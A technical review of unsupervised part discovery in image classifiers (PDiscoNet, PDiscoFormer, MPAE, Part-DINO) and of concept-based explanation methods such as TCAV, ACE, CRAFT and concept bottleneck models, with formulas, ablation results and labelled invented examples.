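Two other approaches became common baselines, though neither includes a classifier. Choudhury and colleagues require the feature vectors within a part to be similar, and each part to resemble the same part in other images more than it resembles any other part. Their network also has to reconstruct each image roughly, by filling every part with its average colour. This favours parts that follow visible edges, which the coarse features of VGG-19 tend to blur.

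The colour rule helps more for some objects than for others. Without it, NMI for the object alone fell from 46.0 to 38.5 on CUB, and from 44.8 to 31.3 on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. Shirts are often one colour, but striped shirts and car wheels are not, as Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge.

The other baseline requires no training beyond that of the backbone. In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) group DINO's patch features for a set of images using k-means clustering. They keep the clusters that are prominent in DINO's attention maps for most of the images, then cluster the patches in them again to get the parts.

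They also compared DINO with a vision transformer of the same design trained on class labels, using 50 photographs of five kinds of animal. DINO's features grouped mainly by body part, while the other transformer's grouped mainly by animal. Training on class labels can therefore weaken the grouping by body part that part discovery needs.

However, clustering uses no information about which divisions matter for a task, so it left the whole face as one part on CelebA.

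### How PDiscoNet gets from parts to a class

PDiscoNet takes the compactness and equivariance assumptions from SCOPS and the link to classification from region grouping. Its backbone, a ResNet-101, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors $z_{ij}$. There are $K$ part prototypes $p^k$ and one more for the background. The value of part map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$a_{ij}^k = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_{ij} - p^k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+1}\exp(-\lVert z_{ij} - p^l\rVert^2)}$$

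The closer a location's vector is to a part's prototype, the larger that part's share of the location. Here is the calculation of these shares for one location with three parts and invented distances.

| | Head | Wing | Tail | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential of minus the distance | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Share of the location | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

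The location belongs mostly to the head, but about a quarter of its feature vector goes to the wing. The part vector adds up these contributions over the grid, which has $H$ rows and $W$ columns:

$$v^k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^k\, z_{ij}$$

The sum is divided by the size of the whole grid, not by the area of the part. If the legs are hidden and their map is close to zero everywhere, their part vector is also close to zero and adds almost nothing to any class's score. PARTICUL's leg detector, however, contributes at full strength even when the legs are hidden.

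A single linear classifier $W_{class}$ scores all the parts. Before it does, PDiscoNet multiplies each part vector, entry by entry, with a learned modulation vector $m_k$:

$$s^k = W_{class}\,(m_k \odot v^k), \qquad s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s^k$$

Without modulation, the classifier would treat a head vector and a tail vector the same way. Training could then make the vectors for all the parts of a bird alike, and a part map that covered the wrong place would still help classification. A separate classifier for each part would also prevent this, but with 16 parts and 200 species it would need about 15 times as many weights as a shared classifier with modulation.

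The last step is a plain average. In this invented example, three parts score two sparrows:

| | Head | Wing | Tail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah sparrow | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Song sparrow | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Song sparrow has the highest score because of the tail. Each part contributes its score divided by three, and these contributions add up exactly to the final score. The average excludes the background map.

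### The penalties and what they prevent

Besides the classification error, PDiscoNet minimises four penalties.

| Penalty | What it measures | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Vertical plus horizontal variance of each part map | A part scattered over the image |
| Orthogonality | Cosine similarity between the vectors of different parts | Several parts that describe the same thing |
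| Equivariance | Mismatch between the part maps of a photograph and of a moved, rotated or resized copy, after reversing the change | A part that depends on where the bird sits in the frame |
| Presence | How far each part's strongest value in a batch falls short of 1 | Parts that never appear, while one part covers the whole object |

The presence penalty replaces Huang and Li's assumption with a much weaker one:

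$$\mathcal{L}_{pres} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max_{b,i,j}\, \bar{a}_{ij}^k(X_b)$$

Here $X_b$ is photograph $b$ of the batch and $\bar{a}$ is the part map, smoothed slightly so that a single location can't satisfy the rule. If three of four parts reach 1 somewhere in the batch and the fourth stays at 0, the penalty is 0.25. A tyre needs to appear in only one photograph of the batch, and nobody has to specify how common tyres are.

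PDiscoNet also uses part dropout, which removes whole part vectors at random during training. A bird's head is often enough to identify the species, so a network trained with the head always available may learn little from the wings.

Van der Klis and colleagues removed these elements one at a time, using 16 parts for CUB and 8 for PartImageNet.

| Version | CUB NMI | CUB accuracy | PartImageNet NMI | PartImageNet accuracy |
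|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDiscoNet | 56.87 | 87.49% | 27.13 | 88.58% |
| No orthogonality | 36.12 | 86.17% | 16.25 | 89.12% |
| No equivariance | 40.22 | 86.60% | 17.55 | 89.90% |
| No presence | 55.18 | 87.21% | 12.22 | 88.52% |
| No concentration | 52.44 | 86.77% | 19.71 | 90.32% |
| No modulation | 53.45 | 86.36% | 19.83 | 89.42% |
| No part dropout | 46.37 | 86.93% | 19.97 | 89.72% |

The presence penalty hardly matters on CUB, where nearly all the birds have the same parts, but on PartImageNet it matters most. Every element improved the parts on both datasets, and on CUB every element also improved classification. On PartImageNet, however, removing any element except the presence penalty made the classifier more accurate.

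The dropout rate involves a similar trade-off. With eight parts on CUB, raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 increased NMI from 49.22 to 54.42 and ARI from 27.27 to 34.56, but reduced accuracy from 87.31% to 83.34%. At 0.9, the network often has to identify the species from a single part, so each part has to be informative by itself, but the network is rarely trained to combine parts. Van der Klis and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.3 and 0.7.

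### PDiscoNet's results

The next table uses 16 parts for CUB and 50 for PartImageNet.

| System | CUB NMI | CUB ARI | CUB accuracy | PartImageNet NMI | PartImageNet ARI | PartImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered DINO features | 50.57 | 26.14 | | 37.81 | 16.50 | |
| Region grouping | 43.92 | 21.10 | 85.93% | 10.19 | 1.05 | 73.20% |
| PDiscoNet | 56.87 | 38.05 | 87.49% | 41.49 | 14.17 | 86.06% |
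| Ordinary ResNet-101 | | | 85.35% | | | 90.81% |

On CUB, PDiscoNet found better parts than either baseline and was two points more accurate than the ordinary network trained in the same way. The gain in accuracy is uncertain, because Huang and Li got 87.7% from their own ordinary ResNet-101. The safer conclusion is that classifying birds through 16 parts reduces accuracy little, if at all.

On PartImageNet, PDiscoNet was less accurate than the ordinary network. Its best accuracy was 89.00%, with 25 parts, and with 50 parts it was almost five percentage points behind the ordinary network. With 50 parts, PDiscoNet did better than clustering on one of the two part scores and worse on the other.

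With eight parts on PartImageNet, different parts tended to appear on different kinds of object. One appeared mostly on two-legged animals, four-legged animals and birds, and another only on fish, reptiles and snakes. In the example images, mammals and birds shared a head part, while reptiles and amphibians had a different one. The parts found by clustering DINO features are harder to name because they appeared about equally often on all kinds of object, including vehicles.

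PDiscoNet's part maps followed object outlines less closely than the clustered maps did. Van der Klis and colleagues warn that this lets background into the part vectors, in addition to the leakage that any deep backbone causes.

### Petals and snakes

A bird's head is compact and appears once. Petals form irregular shapes, and a photograph may show several flowers. A snake's body can stretch across the whole picture. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, argue that PDiscoNet's concentration penalty rules out such parts, and they replace it with total variation:

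$$\mathcal{L}_{tv} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\sum_{i,j}\left|\nabla a_{ij}^k\right|$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the part map from one location to the next. If a map is 1 inside a region and 0 outside, it changes only at the region's boundary, so the penalty grows with the boundary's length. The following example uses three invented parts that each cover 16 locations.

| Shape of the part | Variance | Boundary length |
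|---|---|---|
| A square, 4 by 4 | 2.5 | 16 |
| A snake, 1 by 16 | 21.3 | 34 |
| Two flowers, each 2 wide and 4 high, with centres 10 apart | 26.5 | 24 |

Concentration penalises the snake more than eight times as much as the square, while total variation penalises it about twice as much. If the two flowers are moved until they are 20 locations apart, their variance rises to 101.5, but their boundary stays the same.

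The looser rule allows more kinds of mistake, so PDiscoFormer adds other constraints. An entropy penalty discourages split locations. The location in the worked example, with shares of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01, has an entropy of 0.77. The entropy would be 0 if the head took the whole location.

PDiscoFormer also replaces the softmax with a Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each part's score before computing the shares. The noise is drawn from a distribution that makes each part's chance of having the highest noisy score equal to its share without noise, so the head scores highest in 70% of cases and the wing in 26%. An ambiguous location therefore keeps switching between parts during training until its vector lies clearly closest to one prototype.

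The last addition concerns the background, which should appear in every photograph and usually near the edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{p_0} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\log\Big(\max_{i,j}\; m_{ij}\,\bar{a}_{ij}^{K+1}(X_b)\Big)$$

Here $B$ is the number of photographs in the batch. The weight $m_{ij}$ is 0 at the centre of the image, 0.5 at the middle of each side and 1 at the corners. Without this penalty, the model left the background map empty and used one of the object parts for the background.

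Aniraj and colleagues tested the additions by removing them. On PartImageNet with 25 parts, ARI fell from 59.27 to 25.35 without total variation. NMI fell from 44.71 to 39.16 without the entropy penalty, and to 32.98 with an ordinary softmax.

PDiscoFormer keeps PDiscoNet's other penalties, its part dropout and its averaging of part scores. It changes the modulation step, which now rescales the part vectors and adds a learned offset to each. As a result, a part missing from the photograph no longer has a vector near zero and can still add to the scores.

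### The backbone or the penalties?

PDiscoFormer also has a different backbone, a vision transformer trained with DINOv2. Aniraj and colleagues trained only a few of its components, such as the vectors that encode position, and left the rest frozen. To separate the effect of the backbone from that of the penalties, they tested both sets of penalties with both backbones. These are the results on CUB with 16 parts:

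| Penalties | Backbone | NMI | ARI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoNet | ResNet-101 | 56.87 | 38.05 | 87.49% |
| PDiscoNet | Vision transformer | 68.63 | 43.41 | 84.04% |
| PDiscoFormer | ResNet-101 | 35.64 | 17.61 | 83.84% |
| PDiscoFormer | Vision transformer | 73.38 | 55.83 | 88.72% |

Most of the gain in NMI came from the transformer, and most of the gain in ARI came from the new penalties. With a ResNet, the new penalties made all the results worse. A network whose features don't already group by body part seems to need the stricter assumption that parts are compact.

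On PartImageNet with 50 parts, PDiscoFormer reached an NMI of 46.29, an ARI of 62.21 and 91.01% accuracy. The same transformer trained with PDiscoNet's penalties reached an NMI of 29.48, an ARI of 27.80 and 89.69% accuracy. The gap is much wider than on CUB, as expected given PartImageNet's many snakes, other reptiles and aeroplanes.

### Right answers from misplaced parts

The clearest result comes from the Oxford Flowers dataset, which has 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Nobody has marked their parts, but the dataset includes outlines of the flowers. Aniraj and colleagues merged all the discovered parts in a photograph and measured their overlap with the true outline. With eight parts, they found:

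| System | Backbone | Overlap with the flower | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoNet | ResNet-101 | 49.1% | 81.0% |
| PDiscoNet | Vision transformer | 13.2% | 97.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | Vision transformer | 69.6% | 99.6% |

With the better backbone, PDiscoNet's accuracy rose by 16 points while its parts stopped covering most of the flower. A user would see a classifier that is almost always right, with part evidence that adds up exactly to its answer, but the part maps would mostly fail to show where the flower is.

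This could happen through leakage, if the vector of a patch of leaf carries enough information about the petals to identify the flower. The leaves may also be informative in themselves. Overlap would also be low if the parts covered only a small piece of each flower, but in the published examples with two parts, PDiscoNet didn't find consistent parts of any kind. We can't distinguish these cases by accuracy, which shows only that the part vectors contain enough information to name the class, not whether that information comes from the places marked on the map.

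Tests of PDiscoFormer's components on CUB also suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to part quality. Removing the presence penalty for object parts raised accuracy from 88.72% to 89.04%, but ARI fell from 55.83 to 34.28. Removing the modulation step cut accuracy to 69.73%, but NMI was still 70.70. *DisParQ* reports a similar result for ProtoQuant on PartImageNet. Training ProtoQuant's backbone to classify raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on the backbone's features from 85.2% to 89.1%, but the average overlap between ProtoQuant's parts and the annotated ones fell from 33.7% to 9.3%.

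Part quality therefore has to be measured separately, which requires a dataset with part labels or object outlines. However, the main reason for discovering parts was to avoid needing part labels.

### How many parts?

The designer has to choose $K$ for every method covered here. Hung and colleagues tested SCOPS on faces with five values of $K$. The keypoint error fell from 25.5% with two parts to 15.0% with eight. Using ten parts lowered it only to 14.7%, and the two extra parts matched no recognisable area of the face.

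The best number of parts depends on the object. With two parts, PDiscoFormer divided flowers into the petals and the green calyx beneath them. With more, it tended to cut flowers into arbitrary pieces. Four parts were too few for birds, since the beak and the legs shared one. With 16, the model distinguished several regions of the wing. On PartImageNet, it used about the same number of parts for each kind of object however many were available.

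Extra parts can also cover things that don't belong to the object. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a related model trained on photographs of cats and dogs. With one part, the model covered both animals. With two, it used the second for objects that often appear beside them, and with eight it found more of these spurious parts. Training on class labels encourages the model to use anything that predicts the class, so a sofa that often appears with cats could become a "part" of a cat.

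Scores can hide this problem. *AtomEx* (2026) tested PDiscoFormer on school buses, one of the classes it had learned. NMI rose from 0.088 with 8 parts to 0.17 with both 25 and 50, but so did the value expected by chance, and individual parts matched the annotated ones less cleanly. With 8 parts, 98% of the parts found in the images supported "school bus" more than the average class, but with 50 parts only 69% did, so a user would have the harder task of making sense of many small amounts of evidence for and against the answer.

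### Better parts without class labels

Class labels can reward the wrong regions, so later work has tried to do without labels. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Masked Part Autoencoder (MPAE), which uses none. Its frozen backbone is the same kind of DINOv2 transformer as PDiscoFormer's.

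MPAE hides 90% of the patches in a photograph and trains a network to restore them. From the full photograph, it computes one descriptor for each part and a map that assigns every location to a part. It then fills each hidden location with the descriptor of its part and leaves the visible patches unchanged. If a hidden location on a wing has the wing descriptor, the network can restore it using the colour and texture of visible wing patches nearby. If the map puts sky in the wing part, the restored image will be wrong there, and training corrects the map.

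Its presence rule is also loose, requiring only that every part appear at least once in a small group of images and that every image contain at least one part. When Xia and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32 on CelebA, the model started to use separate parts for sunglasses and hands, and NMI fell from 59.6 to 25.5.

Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, returned to clustering, without any training. They examined 26,459 patches and found that 21.9% contained pixels from more than one part. Patches near a boundary also had more ambiguous features. Their method, Part-DINO, divides the object into regions along visible edges, averages DINOv2's features over each region, and then clusters the regions.

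The systems compare as follows with 16 parts. Nobody has reported PDiscoFormer's scores on CelebA in these comparisons.

| System | Labels for the images | CUB NMI | CUB ARI | CelebA NMI | CelebA ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoNet | Classes | 56.87 | 38.05 | 77.43 | 70.48 |
| PDiscoFormer | Classes | 73.38 | 55.83 | | |
| MPAE | None | 79.00 | 66.56 | 70.21 | 60.33 |
| Part-DINO | None | 65.45 | 46.00 | 41.04 | 25.20 |
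| Clustered DINO features | None | 50.57 | 26.14 | 3.29 | 0.06 |

MPAE, trained without species labels, found better parts than PDiscoFormer on birds, but PDiscoNet remained ahead on faces. PDiscoNet was trained on the identities of the people, which direct attention to the eyes, nose and mouth, where CelebA's five marked points are.

MPAE also showed that NMI and ARI can rise even when the parts get worse. One of its penalties makes each descriptor match only very similar features, so that the model divides objects into parts instead of outlining them whole. When Xia and colleagues removed this penalty on PartImageNet with eight parts, NMI rose from 33.5 to 55.7 and ARI from 65.1 to 76.5, but the parts became worse, and some versions of the model outlined the whole object. With 50 parts, the scores rose only slightly, and the average number of parts per image fell from 9.3 to 3.9.

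This is likely because PartImageNet counts a snake's head and a dog's head as different parts, so a map that only separates snakes from dogs already gives a lot of information about the part labels. On a dataset with many kinds of object, a method can therefore score highly by recognising the object without dividing it into parts.

MPAE and Part-DINO find parts but don't classify images, so they have no decision to explain. A classifier built on their parts would need its own test of whether the evidence attributed to each part came from that part. *Beyond Patches* (2025) is closer to PDiscoNet. It keeps the class labels and all of PDiscoNet's penalties except orthogonality, and adds a penalty that pulls each part towards a learned prototype while keeping the prototypes apart. A margin around each prototype lets the same part look different from class to class, as the heads of two sparrow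 species do.

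## Concept-based explanations, and when a part is one

PDiscoFormer's output for a sparrow might show that the part someone has named "tail" favoured the class "song sparrow", which sounds like a concept-based explanation. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain a model by showing examples, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) argue briefly that explanations of this kind are concept-based. They leave open which discovered parts count as concepts.

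### The survey's argument

Poché and colleagues define a concept as an abstraction of what several samples have in common. For trees, the concepts could be trunk, branch and leaf, which are also parts. Poché and colleagues then compare how part-based and concept-based methods developed. The first part-based models needed labelled parts, and OPAM and PARTICUL later did without them. Similarly, the first concept-based method needed labelled examples of every concept, and later ones discovered concepts in the training images. Users interpret a discovered part or concept in the same way, by looking at a few image patches and working out what they share.

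The last point carries most of the weight, and it is an assumption. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that automatically discovered concepts aren't always interpretable and that very few user studies exist. Their two examples also differ, since only PARTICUL gives each part its own evidence. (The survey's summary table lists both as needing labelled concepts. Its text is right that they don't.)

### TCAV: the user picks the concept

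*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a trained network is to a concept the user chooses. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their features at one layer. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, $v_C$, points towards "striped".

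For every zebra photograph $x$, TCAV computes a directional derivative:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ is the photograph's features at that layer, and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for zebra. If $S_C(x)$ is positive, moving the features slightly towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive $S_C(x)$.

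Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

A birder could use TCAV to test for "yellow above the eye" without retraining the classifier. But she has to think of the concept first, and she won't learn that the classifier relies on a fence in the background unless she tests for fences. The TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that only slightly raises the classifier's zebra output for every zebra image still gets the maximum score of 1.

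### ACE: clusters of image segments

ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, finds candidate concepts for a class without being told what to look for. It works in three steps:

1. Cut about 50 photographs of the class into segments, at three scales from coarse to fine.
2. Resize each segment, run it through the network, and cluster the segments by their features. Drop segments that lie far from the centre of their cluster.
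3. Treat each cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues find "concept" hard to define precisely, so they list requirements instead. Examples of a concept should mean something to people, and preferably the same thing to different people. They should look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also matter for the prediction.

About 30 people tested the first two requirements. When shown six images, one from a different concept, they found the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for human-labelled concepts. They agreed less when describing a concept in one word, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym of it. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can evidently see that patches belong together and still disagree about whether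 they show a part or the whole.

Some of ACE's concepts were surprising. For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

### CRAFT and FACE: concepts by factorisation

Clustering puts each segment in exactly one group, but a patch of a photograph can contain several concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use matrix factorisation to allow for this. They crop many patches from images that the network assigned to one class, including images it got wrong, and run the crops through the network. The features, which are never negative, fill a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. CRAFT approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

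$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. In an invented example, a crop with features (4, 5, 9) consists of two units of the concept (2, 1, 0) and three units of the concept (0, 1, 3).

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts by random numbers $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and records how the class score $Y$ varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

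$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when those are held still. It is not a share of the score. Suppose the score is a plain sum in which one concept adds 3 points and another subtracts 1. Their indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the effect, and nothing in the indices shows that the smaller concept counted against the class. Part evidence in PARTICUL or PDiscoFormer keeps both the sign and the size.

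In Fel and colleagues' opening example, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the error to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in photographs of people shovelling.

The concepts can reproduce the features closely and still misrepresent the decision. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took photographs that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replaced the features with CRAFT's approximation $UW^\top$, and ran the last layer again. For the class "train", only 40% of the answers stayed correct. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty to the factorisation:

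$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\, h(UW^{\top})\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the class probabilities computed from the approximation differ from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the body fur first. Both rankings sound reasonable, so a user couldn't choose between them by intuition. Bhusal and colleagues compared the methods by removing the top-ranked concepts from the features and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. On ImageNet, FACE scored 0.89 and CRAFT 0.75, where a higher score means a faster fall. This is evidence that FACE better identifies which features matter, but it doesn't check the highlighted pixels, because the photographs weren't changed. They also ran no study with people,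 so FACE's concepts could still be harder to recognise than CRAFT's.

### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV, ACE, CRAFT and FACE all explain a finished network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make concepts a step in the decision, as part-based classifiers do with parts. Their model has the form $f(g(x))$. The network $g$ predicts a value for each concept, and $f$ predicts the class from those values alone. Joint training minimises

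$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g(x_i),\, c_i\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong classes and $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of concept $j$. Alternatively, a designer can train $g$ on the concept labels first and then train $f$ on the predictions of $g$.

For CUB, Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single linear layer for $f$. Joint training reached 80.1% accuracy and sequential training 75.7%, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. If a bottleneck model mistakes brown wings for black ones, a user can correct the value and $f$ computes a new answer. With a part-based classifier, she could delete the wing's evidence but couldn't specify that the wing is brown.

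CUB's original answers are noisy, so Koh and colleagues set the 112 concept labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings". *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that all photographs of a species then have identical concept labels. A network could therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and recalling its attributes, even for a bird whose wings are out of view.

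Something like this does seem to happen. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which Raman and colleagues covered the image region containing a concept, and the bottleneck models still predicted the concept. Supplying the concept names by hand therefore doesn't guarantee that a prediction of "black wings" comes from the wings.

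*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) builds a bottleneck out of discovered concepts. Its model, G-CBM, passes 70×70-pixel patches through a frozen network one at a time and factorises the features as CRAFT does. Each concept becomes a node in a graph, and the node's features are an average over the patches, weighted by how much of the concept each patch contains. A graph attention network, in which every node receives information from all the others, then predicts the class.

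G-CBM processes each patch separately, so the features that enter a node can't contain anything from outside its patches. But it then mixes the nodes, so no concept has its own share of the final score. Hossain and colleagues rank the concepts by how sensitive the answer is to each node, which again gives the size of a concept's effect but not its sign. Performance fell faster when they zeroed the top-ranked nodes first than when they zeroed nodes in random order, so the ranking carries information about the decision.

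Mixing also made the model more accurate. On HAM10000, a set of skin photographs, G-CBM ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless mole 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% when a linear classifier replaced the graph network. A designer who wants evidence that can be summed may have to accept lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues give the discovered concepts cautious names, such as "lesion-boundary-like".

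### Four conditions for a part

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as any function that gives each input a value between 0 and 1. This definition lets them fit TCAV, concept bottleneck models, ProtoTree and PIP-Net into one mathematical scheme. The highest value in a PDiscoFormer part map would also count as a concept, even if the part fell on heads in some photographs and on fences in others. Kůr and colleagues state explicitly that a concept's meaning must be evaluated separately.

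To explain a decision to a person, a discovered part has to satisfy four stricter conditions:

- Consistency: it marks the same thing in different photographs.
- Name: people who look at examples can say what it is, and they mostly agree.
- Share: the system computes how much the part contributed to the decision.
- Faithfulness: the contribution really comes from what the part marks.

NMI, ARI and the consistency score for prototypes all measure some form of consistency. Pardyl and colleagues illustrate consistency in DisParQ with sets of five photographs in which one concept marks the same part of every bird, such as the tail. Ghorbani and colleagues' one-word test is a simple way to measure whether people agree on a part's name. The test is useful even for a consistent part, because a map may always cover the same patch of a bird's shoulder, yet that patch may have no everyday name.

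The share is where built-in parts have an advantage over post-hoc concepts. A method like CRAFT explains an approximation of the network, and Kůr and colleagues work out how far the sum of the concepts' contributions can then be from the real class score:

$$\text{attribution error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} + \text{additivity error}$$

The fidelity error is the change in the class score when the approximate features replace the real ones. It can't exceed the error in the features multiplied by $L_g$, the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a difference. The additivity error is the gap between the approximate model's score and the sum of the contributions. It is zero if that score is a weighted sum of the concept amounts plus a constant.

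For example, if the features are off by 0.2 and $L_g$ is 3, the class score is off by at most 0.6. All errors here are root-mean-square averages over many images. In Kůr and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50, the actual fidelity error was between a tenth and a quarter of the limit. For a method that rebuilds the features nonlinearly, the limit on the attribution error was at least hundreds of times too high, so it is useless in practice.

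PDiscoFormer needs no such guarantee, because its part evidence adds up exactly to the class score. Leakage can still make that evidence unfaithful.

### One sparrow, four checks

This example, with invented numbers, applies the conditions to a four-part classifier built like PDiscoFormer. The classifier misclassifies a photograph of a Savannah sparrow as a song sparrow. A part's lead is its score for song sparrow minus its score for Savannah sparrow, divided by four because the classifier averages over the parts.

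| Part | Marks the same thing in | Most common name | Lead for song sparrow | Lead with the rest of the photograph hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 of 100 photographs | Head (19 of 20 people) | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 91 of 100 photographs | Wing (17 of 20 people) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 88 of 100 photographs | Tail (18 of 20 people) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 52 of 100 photographs | Legs (8 of 20 people) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
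| Sum | | | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The explanation on the screen would show the tail as the cause of the mistake. The tail is a consistent part with a clear name, and its lead of 0.9 is exactly what the classifier used. But when only the tail is visible, the lead shrinks to 0.1. Most of the lead seems to have come from elsewhere in the photograph, so a birder would learn little about the mistake by studying the tail.

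Part 4 fails earlier, even though its share is computed correctly and passes the hiding test. It falls on the legs in about half of the photographs and on the branch below them in most of the others, and people can't agree on what to call it. Only the head and the wing work as concepts here.

In the hiding test, the lead might have dropped only because a photograph with everything but the tail blacked out looks unlike any image in the training set. Training the classifier on partly hidden images, or computing the tail's features from the tail alone, makes the result easier to interpret.

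### Part names for a network without parts

A user may want a part-based explanation of a network that has no parts of its own. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) automatically copy part names from images labelled by people to unlabelled ones. For CUB and Stanford Cars, they labelled parts in 15% of the images of each class. For any other image, their system finds a labelled image that looks similar, matches small regions of the two by their features, and copies the part names across. On PartImageNet, where they could check the result, the system named an average of 84% of the regions correctly.

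The system then searches for small sets of regions that are enough for the network's decision. A set is sufficient if the score of the correct class stays above 90% of its original value when everything else in the image is blurred. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any region would push the score below that threshold. With the copied names, such a set might be "head, wing, beak". One image can have several such sets. Finally, the system looks for a short list of sets that covers all the images of a class, repeatedly picking the set that explains the most images not yet covered.

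This approach handles naming well because people chose the names, and it tests sufficiency on the network itself. An explanation such as "head, wing, beak" means that the three parts together were enough, but it doesn't show how much each one mattered. The same list can also hold for several species, as Rathore and Tadepalli note, so it may not explain why the network chose one sparrow species over another.

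### Concepts that are not parts

Many concepts are not parts. A zebra's stripes cover its whole body, so a part-based classifier would spread their effect over the evidence for the head, the legs and the other parts. Context is even harder to express in terms of parts. CRAFT's main concepts for "chain saw" seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, and only the first two belong to the saw. PDiscoNet's average excludes the background map, so a fence in a photo of a bird can affect the decision only through one of the object parts, and the explanation will attribute the fence's effect to the bird.

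Even in CUB, some attributes, such as size, describe the whole bird rather than a part. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* leaves these out and assigns 248 others to seven parts.

The arrangement of parts can matter as well. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random onto a blank image. For 20 of their 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these collages, so it barely needed the arrangement for those classes. Arrangement may matter more for the others, and a sum of part evidence can't represent it. Rathore and Tadepalli added relations such as "the head is above the body" to their rules. On birds and cars, these rules covered more images than plain lists of parts did.

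### Which property of the head?

In the invented example, the head favoured Savannah sparrow by 0.6, but the part evidence doesn't show whether the reason was the yellow near the eye or the shape of the beak.

Adding smaller parts helps only up to a point. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, uses part names as concepts and reports how much of the image each part covers. In one of its datasets, a beak covers 0.7% of the image on average, or between one and two locations on a 14 by 14 grid. The yellow mark near a sparrow's eye is smaller still, and even a perfect map of it wouldn't show whether its colour or its shape affected the classification.

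Part-linked attributes combine a part with a concept bottleneck. The model predicts properties such as "eye colour: black" from the features of the part they belong to, and a linear layer uses these properties to predict the class. If the model gives "yellow near the eye" a probability of 0.9, and this attribute has a weight of 0.5 for Savannah sparrow, it contributes 0.45 of the head's 0.6 points. A beak attribute with a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.3 would contribute the other 0.15. The user can check each attribute against the photograph and correct it if it is wrong.

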